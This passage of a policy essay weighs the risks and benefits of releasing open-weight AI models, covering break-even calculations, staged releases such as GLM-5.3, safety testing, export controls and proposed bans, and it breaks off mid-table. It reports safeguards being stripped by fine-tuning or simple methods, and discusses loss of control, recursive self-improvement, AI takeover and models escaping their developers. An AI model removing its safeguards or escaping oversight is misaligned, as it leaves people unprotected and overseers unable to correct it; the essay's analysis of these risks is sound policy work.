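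People who accept part of this argument often reject the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release a model openly only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, so uncertainty would be a reason not to release it. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, supports the third step by arguing that later advances in safety do nothing for models already in circulation. By 2035, anyone may be able to trick today's models, and the biological information they contain will be as deadly as it is now. Artzi sees real value in open models but thinks imperfect safeguards are still useful, as a locked cabinet is for a pistol. Even Lambert, writing in Interconnects in April 2026, accepted that hacking ability might make some releases "morally grey".

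Hardly anyone campaigns to restrict open weights. Scott Alexander reported in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. He knew of none that had made restrictions central to its work.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Some supporters of open weights accused Anthropic of wanting them banned to protect its business. Dario Amodei denied this in Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, writing that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

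Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear has little to do with openness, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones for these risks. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

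Amodei asks for three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop smuggling. It should also deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release, while less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to some of this, since preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in its interest too.

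Amodei agrees with the July letter from Microsoft and others that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants testing to settle the question.

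The first two measures would hold back Anthropic's cheapest rivals, although that does not make them wrong. A bigger problem is that the statement does not explain what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. A closed developer can add filters and try again, but an open developer may have no safeguard that survives release, and could then only withhold the weights. Amodei mentions a possible solution, modular training, which lets a developer publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge. Until methods like that work on the largest models, mandatory testing could have much the same effect on a dangerous open model as a ban. Alexander called the statement ambiguous because the industry expected open models with dangerous hacking skills within a year. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month after Amodei wrote.

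### Putting numbers on the argument

Suppose a release brings a benefit B each year, beyond what people would get from the next-best access. It adds p to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost L. It may also reduce, by c, the yearly chance that a company or government entrenches itself in power, which would cost M. The release is then worth it if

B + cM > pL

Suppose B is $25 billion a year, L is $10 trillion and c is zero. The release breaks even when p is $25 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 0.25% a year. The world gains on average from the release only if the added risk is lower than that.

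The $25 billion is close to the savings that Nagle and Yue estimated users missed in 2025. It is high for a single release, since they estimated that losing every open model would cost hosted users roughly $1 billion extra. The table gives the break-even p for other illustrative values, again with c at zero.

| Yearly benefit | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
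| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| $25 billion | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The break-even points differ by a factor of 10,000, and all the values behind them are at least arguable.

If entrenched power would be as bad as the other catastrophe, so that M equals L, adding c makes the break-even p equal to B/L + c. A release that cut the yearly chance of entrenchment by 0.25 percentage points would then double the acceptable risk in the first example, from 0.25% to 0.5%. If the release instead helped repressive governments and raised that chance by the same amount, c would be negative and no added risk would be acceptable.

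Nobody has measured p or c. The largest laboratory trial did not establish whether AI helped or hindered novices, and investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used. Even decades without a catastrophe would not show that a release was worth the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.25% a year, it would take about 277 years to have an even chance of seeing one.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses at the harm from open models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. He thinks such models would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year and kill about 100,000 people a year on average, assuming closed models would otherwise have good safeguards. Valuing each life at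 $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is four to forty times the $25 billion in the example.

The guess depends heavily on rare, enormous events. Greenblatt puts Covid's toll at 30 million, so a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that size gives only 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 requires a somewhat higher probability or deadlier pandemics. A reader calculated that 100,000 deaths would add about 4% to the average yearly toll of epidemics since 1900, adjusted for today's population. Greenblatt also thinks that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level, so p depends on government action as well as the model's capabilities.

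The formula also leaves out how benefit and danger change over time. A model's benefit fades as better models replace it, but its copies remain. Suppose the $25 billion halves every year, for a total of about $50 billion, while the danger stays the same for ten years. The break-even p is then 0.05% a year instead of 0.25%. Supporters can fairly answer that the danger usually fades too, because defences improve and an old model adds little once attackers have a newer one. This was certainly true of GPT-2. Mcmurchie's worry is more convincing for an ability that remains dangerous whatever comes later, such as making a known virus.

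### The value of waiting

When a decision is irreversible, a positive expected value may not be enough to justify making it now. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes this problem for land development. Because a developed wilderness cannot be restored, leaving it alone keeps the option to develop it later, after learning more about what it is worth. Preserving it therefore has an additional value, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

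Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Its lifetime benefits would be $50 billion if its developer published it today, or $35 billion if the developer waited six months. A dangerous model would also cause $400 billion in expected losses. Publishing today has a positive expected value of $50 billion − 10% × $400 billion, or $10 billion, but waiting is worth more if six months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then publish only a safe model, for an expected value of 90% × $35 billion, or $31.5 billion.

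The gain comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, publishing after six months is worth −$5 billion, and the delay has only reduced the benefits.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. That assumption is only partly true of AI. Outside researchers learn many things about a model only once they have its weights, and criminals reveal how they would use an unrestricted model only once they have one. But closed models of similar ability usually come out months earlier, and their developers can see what people try to do with them. Waiting to release weights is therefore more informative for a model that trails the best closed models than for one that leads them.

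Delaying release can also have irreversible effects. If a company or government used the delay to entrench itself, publishing the weights afterwards might come too late to help. So the case for delay is strongest when the delay is short and defenders have something specific to learn from it.

Alexander would rather let releases continue and learn from what happens. He argues that democracies hate preparing for disasters but respond forcefully after a small one, which he calls a "foreshock". He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an attack that would have killed one person will kill two, and the government will panic and ban everything. He is willing to accept billion-dollar hacks and a few deaths because he thinks a fight for preventive limits would fail and use up political support needed for other causes.

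This works only if the small disaster comes first. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the two stages. If serious attempts came once every five years on average, there would be about an 82% chance of a year passing without one. A ban after the first attack would also leave every published model in circulation, including the one the attacker used, so it would protect people only from later, stronger models. His approach is much more reasonable for hacking, where small attacks happen daily.

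### Could one technology be too dangerous for everyone to have?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for caution in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

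Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom considers this luck, because nobody knew in advance that physics would turn out that way. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could have tried to keep the method secret, but somebody would have rediscovered it, leaked it, or published it in the belief that the benefits outweighed the risks.

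Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Such an economic loss would exceed $500 trillion, so a model release worth $25 billion a year would break even if its yearly chance of causing that loss were about 0.005%.

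Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. Open weights matter here because an open model gives a new ability to everyone at once, including the few people who would use it to destroy. A model could also help someone discover a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

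But withholding weights would not make a vulnerable world safe for long, since other developers would eventually reach the same ability. Bostrom thinks general protection would take constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government, which is close to what supporters of open weights most fear. So anyone who takes his hypothesis seriously has reason to worry about M as well as L. He also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. These measures restrict freedom far less and reduce p for every model, including those already published.

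### "Someone else will release it anyway"

If a release's risks outweigh its benefits, the prospect of a rival publishing an equally capable model within months does not make it worthwhile. Developers often say that withholding their model in that situation protects nobody. But if the rival will publish in six months, going first adds only six months of both benefit and risk, which reduces the two in the same proportion.

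The answer can change if defences improve during those six months. Say p is 0.5% a year at first and falls to 0.1% once software makers have fixed the worst flaws. With the earlier figures for B and L, publishing immediately costs the world a net $12.5 billion over the six months. After the fixes, the same model brings a net gain of $15 billion a year. A developer in this position should wait even if it knows its rival will wait no longer than six months.

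A rival's release is rarely certain. One company may publish partly because another did, and each can cite the other's release to justify its own. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the decision rests solely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and judged independently, at least one would publish it about 65% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic developer, and a secret gets out the same way in one of Bostrom's stories.

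Hedlin (2026) makes a national version of the same reply in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He argues that if the United States abandoned open models, Chinese ones with weaker safeguards would spread everywhere, so the United States should build safer open models instead. American researchers could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and share them, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the American and Chinese governments could agree on standards more easily if both countries had open models for the standards to cover.

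Hedlin's argument applies well to ordinary users, who would get a safer model by default, but much less well to attackers. Someone who wants help with a weapon will download the most useful model available, and releasing a safer one does not remove the others. Safer American models would reduce that danger only if they led Chinese developers to adopt the same methods or agree to common limits.

### Can a tiny probability justify a ban?

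If the loss L is large enough, almost any probability p seems to justify withholding a model. At $10 million a life, human extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, so a release worth $25 billion a year would be justified only if it added less than a one-in-three-million chance of extinction each year. Nobody can estimate a risk that precisely. The same reasoning could have been used to justify withholding GPT-2, and perhaps banning the sale of biology textbooks. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that people called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and again after GPT-4 in 2023, and that the fear subsided both times.

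Opponents of release can make their case without such numbers. American regulators aim to keep a nuclear reactor's chance of serious core damage below 0.01% a year. Greenblatt's guess of 0.1% a year is ten times that, and a pandemic would normally kill far more people than a reactor accident. Opponents can also agree to count only catastrophes with a described route and some evidence for each step. GPT-2 would easily have been cleared for release under that rule. A model that solves laboratory problems better than most virologists needs a closer look, though some steps on the route to a weapon are still poorly understood.

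A limit of that kind seems sensible, but it has to apply to both sides. Supporters cannot dismiss a small p as speculation and then rely on an equally speculative c.

### Power and rights

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that a company that controls access to the frontier starts to see itself as the technology's governor. Many of its leaders may be thoughtful, but "good intentions are not a governance system". Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which earns money from customers who use open models, but the point holds regardless of who makes it. A calculation that counts only biological and cyber attacks would leave out a permanent loss of political freedom, which could be as bad as a pandemic.

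Amodei would agree about M, because his greatest fear is a government that uses AI to make its power permanent. The two sides disagree about c. Supporters think open weights make entrenched power less likely, while Amodei thinks keeping chips away from authoritarian states would do more to prevent it. Opponents can again point out that open models lag and are useful to repressive governments, and add that inspecting the leading laboratories would protect against a takeover without helping attackers. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats open weights as the main defence, but it is weaker if the inspections never happen or if the inspectors answer to the group they are supposed to restrain.

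Another objection is that if people have a right to think, write and compute without permission, adding up dollars is the wrong way to decide whether to take it away. Similarly, a government does not close a newspaper because it calculates that readers would lose only $2 million.

But the people a pandemic would kill have rights as well, and nobody asked them to accept the risk. Even Robert Nozick, one of the firmest defenders of individual rights, left open in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether rights must give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". The objection also counts strongly against searching homes for downloaded models but less against a rule for the developer of a very large one, because a right to use what one has does not oblige a developer such as Moonshot to publish anything. A company that voluntarily withholds its weights violates nobody's rights. A law that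 forbids a willing company to publish is harder to justify, and the government should have to show a serious danger before imposing one.

### Does the gravest danger come from closed laboratories?

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post of 24 November, locates the greatest danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people can no longer control them. The author, who works for a company that serves open models, argues that current open models are not capable enough to start this process, and that groups outside the leading laboratories lack the computing power. On this view, governments should stop frontier development, which does not require a ban on open weights.

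*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reports that two closed laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, intend AI systems to do most of their AI development within about two years, with less human oversight. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the estimate, removed the most useful evidence from the published version, and was about to sell shares to the public.

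Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, has an obvious interest in that finding, but Tse and colleagues promise to add the risk if evidence appears. The best-known case of models escaping their developer's control, the attack on Hugging Face, did begin inside a closed company.

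Researchers have had little opportunity to observe highly capable open models, so the lack of evidence of catastrophic risk is not very reassuring. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a plan for what to do if control of such a model is lost. Even if Anthropic learned to control Claude perfectly, that would not help control an open model run by thousands of other groups, many of them without precautions.

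Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave that essay's author a different answer. He expects closed systems to be so far ahead by the time it matters that they could detect and stop whatever anyone did with an open model. The essay objects that this would require something like worldwide surveillance by about 2028, and that governments could not agree on it so quickly. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a more modest version of Kokotajlo's point, in which well-behaved closed models give people about six months to prepare for a dangerous open one. This depends on the closed models behaving well, which Alexander says nobody yet knows how to ensure.

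Greenblatt thinks publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, despite his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year. His reasons are that outside researchers could use the models to work on controlling later AI systems and that the public would see what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open models would offset one year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced the total by one part in 16,000.

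Nobody could detect an effect that small, or rule out an equally small one in the other direction. Greenblatt himself mentions that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. His calculation has the same weakness as the argument from extinction, but its enormous number favours release. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and refuses to campaign for publishing such models, which seems wise given how little anyone knows about the benefit.

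He would also change his view if laboratories gave safety researchers better access to closed models, if open models could speed up AI research by about half, or if open models could copy and sustain themselves without human help. If METR is right about Anthropic, the best closed models may already speed up research that much inside a well-equipped laboratory. An open model several months behind might do the same during 2027, but only for a group with enough computing power to use it.

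Opponents of open release can therefore accept that closed laboratories are the greater danger. A larger risk elsewhere does not reduce p, and governments can regulate both. The comparison does affect priorities, because a government with little time and few experts would gain more from inspecting the companies that are automating AI research than from trying to stop the open release of a model that is months behind theirs.

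### The preparation window

Many people on both sides could accept a compromise between releasing a model as soon as it is ready and never releasing it, which is to use the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders get each new capability first, and everyone else gets the benefits of open weights later. Lambert, who opposes restrictions on open models, called a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" in April 2026. By that autumn, Barry's estimate of the lag in hacking ability was at the short end of that range.

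Using the earlier figures, a six-month delay costs at most $12.5 billion, and less if people can use closed models in the meantime. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to cut the total chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe over the model's life by more than 0.125 percentage points. Open models already lag behind closed ones, so much of the cost is unavoidable, whether or not defenders use the time.

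Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt so far to give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was much shorter, at two weeks. Z.ai's security partners, admitted through what Axios described as a tiered programme, could find flaws in that time, but most owners of the affected software could not have installed the fixes.

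antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, objects that restricted access can arm the wrong people. Volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot find all the bugs they could if they are outside the official programmes, while well-connected or well-funded groups get the best models or train open ones to hack. His objection is to who gets access during the window, and admitting many more maintainers would answer most of it.

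How long the window needs to be depends on the harm. A few months may be enough for a browser maker, but biological defences could take several years, so a six-month lag would end with most of the work undone. Tse and colleagues suggest that whether a model is acceptable depends on how resilient society is when it comes out. For biology, a working screening system is therefore a better signal for release than a calendar date.

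The window also depends on closed models staying ahead. If a dangerous ability appeared first in an open model, defenders would have no time to prepare. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open releases that are more capable than the best closed models. Open models may soon reach that point in narrow fields. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 already scores slightly higher at finding known software flaws than Mythos 5 did at launch.

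## Which rules could limit dangerous releases and keep local use free?

Only a few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, so a rule that applies before publication affects few people. Once the weights are public, a rule has to apply to everyone who might have a copy, and it interferes with people who run harmless models at home. Governments can also leave the models alone and act on what an attacker would need or target.

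### Testing before release

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to test the most powerful models, including open ones. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's technical documentation requirements. They lose that exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must then evaluate the model, test it against hostile use, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

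A common estimate of the amount of computing is

training operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would pass the European limit after about 16 trillion tokens of training. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion and would need about 42 trillion. Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion for the original GLM-5, which was about the same size. GLM-5.3, the open model with the most worrying hacking skills, may therefore fall below the limit unless later training added a lot more. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only after someone notices what it can do.

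The United States has no comparable federal requirement. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended monitoring the risks so that the government could act later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised to encourage open models.

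The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Moonshot and Z.ai are not among them, so the accord doesn't cover the developers of the leading open models.

Mandatory testing, which Amodei also wants, would affect ordinary users little beyond making them wait for the largest models. What it would prevent depends on the tests. As CAISI noted of GLM-5.2, resistance to hostile prompts offers little protection once people host a model themselves. Testers therefore need to remove the model's refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then measure what it can do.

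Rules also need to attach consequences to the results. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability four days before its weights were due. Moonshot released the weights on schedule, and no law required it to do otherwise.

### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer expands access in steps. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, and then offered the model more widely on its own servers. It published the weights on 28 August, although noze, an Italian technology company, gives the date as 25 August.

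Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company also reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Only the refusal training could still apply once someone had downloaded the model.

The delay gave Z.ai's partners two weeks to use the model before attackers could download it. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These measures helped somewhat, but the delay made up only 14 of the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders had most of that time to prepare because Z.ai was behind.

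Little evidence suggests that the extra time produced durable safeguards. Anthropic later got past the safeguards with simple methods, and Irregular encountered no refusals when it simulated attacks, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported.

The public also learned little before the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and Anthropic and Irregular published theirs after that. More independent information became public during the shorter gap before K3's release, even though Moonshot had not presented that gap as a safety measure.

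The delay may matter most as a precedent, because a company that has once accepted a safety reason to wait will find it harder to dismiss that reason next time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before. Wagner is not a detached observer, since his organisation works with Z.ai.

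*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but Z.ai went ahead on its own timetable.

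Staging a release inconveniences ordinary users very little, since they can use the hosted model or an older download while they wait. A delay is more useful if it lasts until specific conditions are met. Z.ai could have waited until an outside tester had published results and the makers of the most exposed software had shipped fixes. That would have taken longer than two weeks, and a rival could have released its model first.

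### Two ways to decide what to publish

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 tries to supply such conditions. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, including hostile users, mistakes and faults in the model.
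- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once its safeguards are gone.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three create more risk than society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous to release now could become acceptable as defences improve.

Tse and colleagues set stricter thresholds for open release because the developer can't block requests or close accounts once the weights are public. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and a closed provider stops 95% of them, so 50 get help. If the developer publishes the weights and all 1,000 get help, the model must be at most one-twentieth as useful to each of them to avoid doing more harm overall.

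An open release also reaches every kind of attacker at once, including beginners who download a copy that somebody else has removed the safeguards from. Developers should therefore judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could do with it after fine-tuning, whereas they can judge a closed model with its filters in place, provided the filters work.

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full if the risk stays acceptable even after someone modifies it. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one.

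This is a sensible way to think about the problem but a weak rule. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no numbers for combining the dimensions, so a developer that wants to publish can usually find a favourable reading. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staging without assigning it to a zone. If it was yellow on 14 August, full release could become acceptable only after its safeguards became hard to remove or society became more resilient, and two weeks is very little time for either.

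CFG's *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) gives outside bodies a larger role in the decision. It recommends that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, whereas Tse and colleagues weigh added risk against added benefit and allow developers to reach different answers.

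Most models would stay open under CFG's plan. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download its weights through a verified-access programme, much as they now apply for genetic and medical records from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without obtaining the weights.

Verified downloads are the weaker of these two ideas. If 500 researchers each had a 99.9% chance of keeping the file safe for a year, there would be a 39% chance of at least one leak. Meta's first Llama model leaked within about a week under a similar arrangement. A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers don't hold copies of the file, but it leaves them dependent on a gatekeeper. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness.

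### Sites that host weights and companies that rent out chips

After a model is published, a few large websites still control the easiest way to get it. Tse and colleagues name Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope. They consider identity checks and monitoring, both by these platforms and by the companies that run models, to be among the main remaining controls. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has also called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses.

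A law could require these sites to remove models built for crime and to check the identity of anyone who downloads one of the very largest files. Such a law would mostly stop casual misuse. By 2 September, according to noze, users had downloaded the official GLM-5.3 files about 94,000 times and one group's compressed copies about 75,000 times. Several other groups had also uploaded versions, and deleting Z.ai's page would have left all of these groups' copies online.

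Identity checks that covered only the largest models would not affect people who download small ones. Extending the checks to every model would create a record of who uses which local AI, which is part of what local users want to avoid.

Cloud companies are a better place to look for dangerous use of large models, since most attackers don't own a data-centre server. A government could require providers to verify the identity of anyone who rents, say, eight or more top-end GPUs. Providers would only need to keep a record that investigators could use after an attack, without reading customers' requests. The rule would miss attackers who use foreign providers, stolen accounts or their own hardware.

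Z.ai has included a limited hosting rule in GLM-5.3's licence, which requires a security review for the largest hosts. Z.ai decides what the review involves, according to noze. The clause covers the giant cloud companies, which already have security departments, but not a small host with no filters. It makes sense as a way to bargain with large competitors but does little for safety.

### Export controls

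Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare, that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A published file is a poor chokepoint, as the history of the encryption program PGP shows. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Copies spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann but dropped the case in 1996, and the government relaxed most of the controls by 2000.

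A capable programmer could write another encryption program like PGP, but hardly anyone can train another frontier model like Kimi K3. So export controls could hold back Kimi K3's successor, even though they can't retrieve the model already released.

China may soon try this through export controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so K3 and GLM-5.3 would stay available. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported.

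If Beijing adopts the draft and applies it to new weights, it will gain some control over many of the best open models before anyone can download them. The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, and licences could help with that, but they could also let officials favour friendly countries or keep the best models in China.

The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, but the US order of June 2026 treated such access to Claude as an export. Neither approach would help much against an attacker who already has GLM-5.3.

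The American government has had more success controlling chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models. It will do less to stop people from running existing models, partly because, according to noze, Z.ai's instructions for GLM-5.3 already cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

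Chip controls affect users elsewhere indirectly. These users keep the models they have already downloaded but may get fewer or weaker open models in future. If the controls work, they will reduce both the dangers and the benefits of new releases.

### Could the United States ban Chinese models?

As of early December 2026, the United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Officials were also discussing security warnings and limits on government purchasing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not listed any of the developers by mid-October.

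In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The report gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The measure would aim to embarrass companies into switching without angering industry or Beijing. Congress has meanwhile advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

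The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues for stronger action in a joint report of 20 November. It compares Chinese models to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American carriers. The carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

The comparison reasonably describes how dependence grows, but models are usually easier to replace than equipment installed on thousands of towers. Lindy switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek in June and could presumably switch again, though a company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model over several years would find it harder. The committee is also right that ordinary tests could miss hidden behaviour, but the government should respond by protecting its most sensitive systems first, which doesn't require a ban for everyone.

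In *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, 2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Whether it could be implemented depends on whom it covers. A government can tell its own agencies what to use and check that they comply. It can also fine large companies, although the committee itself finds that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. A company may not know that a product it buys contains a Chinese model, since developers fine-tune, merge and rename models.

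A ban on private use would be much harder to enforce. Someone running GLM-5.3 on a disconnected machine sends no signal, so the police would have to search the machine or rely on informants. Most law-abiding people would delete their copies but most criminals would not, so a general ban meant to stop attackers would mostly take the models away from defenders. A ban on government use makes some sense as a protection against spying or dependence.

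### Punishing misuse and protecting the targets

Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever model the intruder uses. Prosecuting misuse doesn't restrict honest users, and it deters people who fear being caught. It does much less to deter a gang in a country that won't extradite its members, or someone willing to die in an attack.

Legislators can also criminalise a tool that has no legitimate purpose. The British government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of possessing an AI model designed to make sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police can enforce such a law when they seize a suspect's computer for other reasons, and it does not restrict general-purpose models. A similar law about hacking would be much harder to write, because security testers also need models that can attack networks.

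Developers would have a reason to be careful if they were liable for what strangers do with their models. But Tse and colleagues note that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm. Under European rules, someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, but the Commission's guidelines suggest this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold spares hobbyists excessive paperwork, but it also exempts someone who spends $50 removing a model's refusals and posts the result.

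Hardening society protects against model copies that have already been released. It is easier to enforce than a ban, because inspectors can check whether a DNA company screens its orders, and faster software updates don't require knowing who runs which model. Taxpayers, DNA sellers and software makers bear the costs. In the Concordia and Z.ai framework's terms, hardening raises the amount of risk a society can absorb, so more models become safe to publish.

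It is slow, though, and does not cover everything. No screening system protects a teenager whose classmates make fake sexual images on a gaming computer, so dealing with that kind of abuse still requires criminal law and quick removal of the images by websites.

### What would change at home?

Most of these rules need not affect someone who runs a 30-billion-weight model on a home computer if legislators limit the checks to the largest models and the largest rentals, as assumed in the table.

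| Rule | Who has to obey | Effect on the home user |
|---|---|---|
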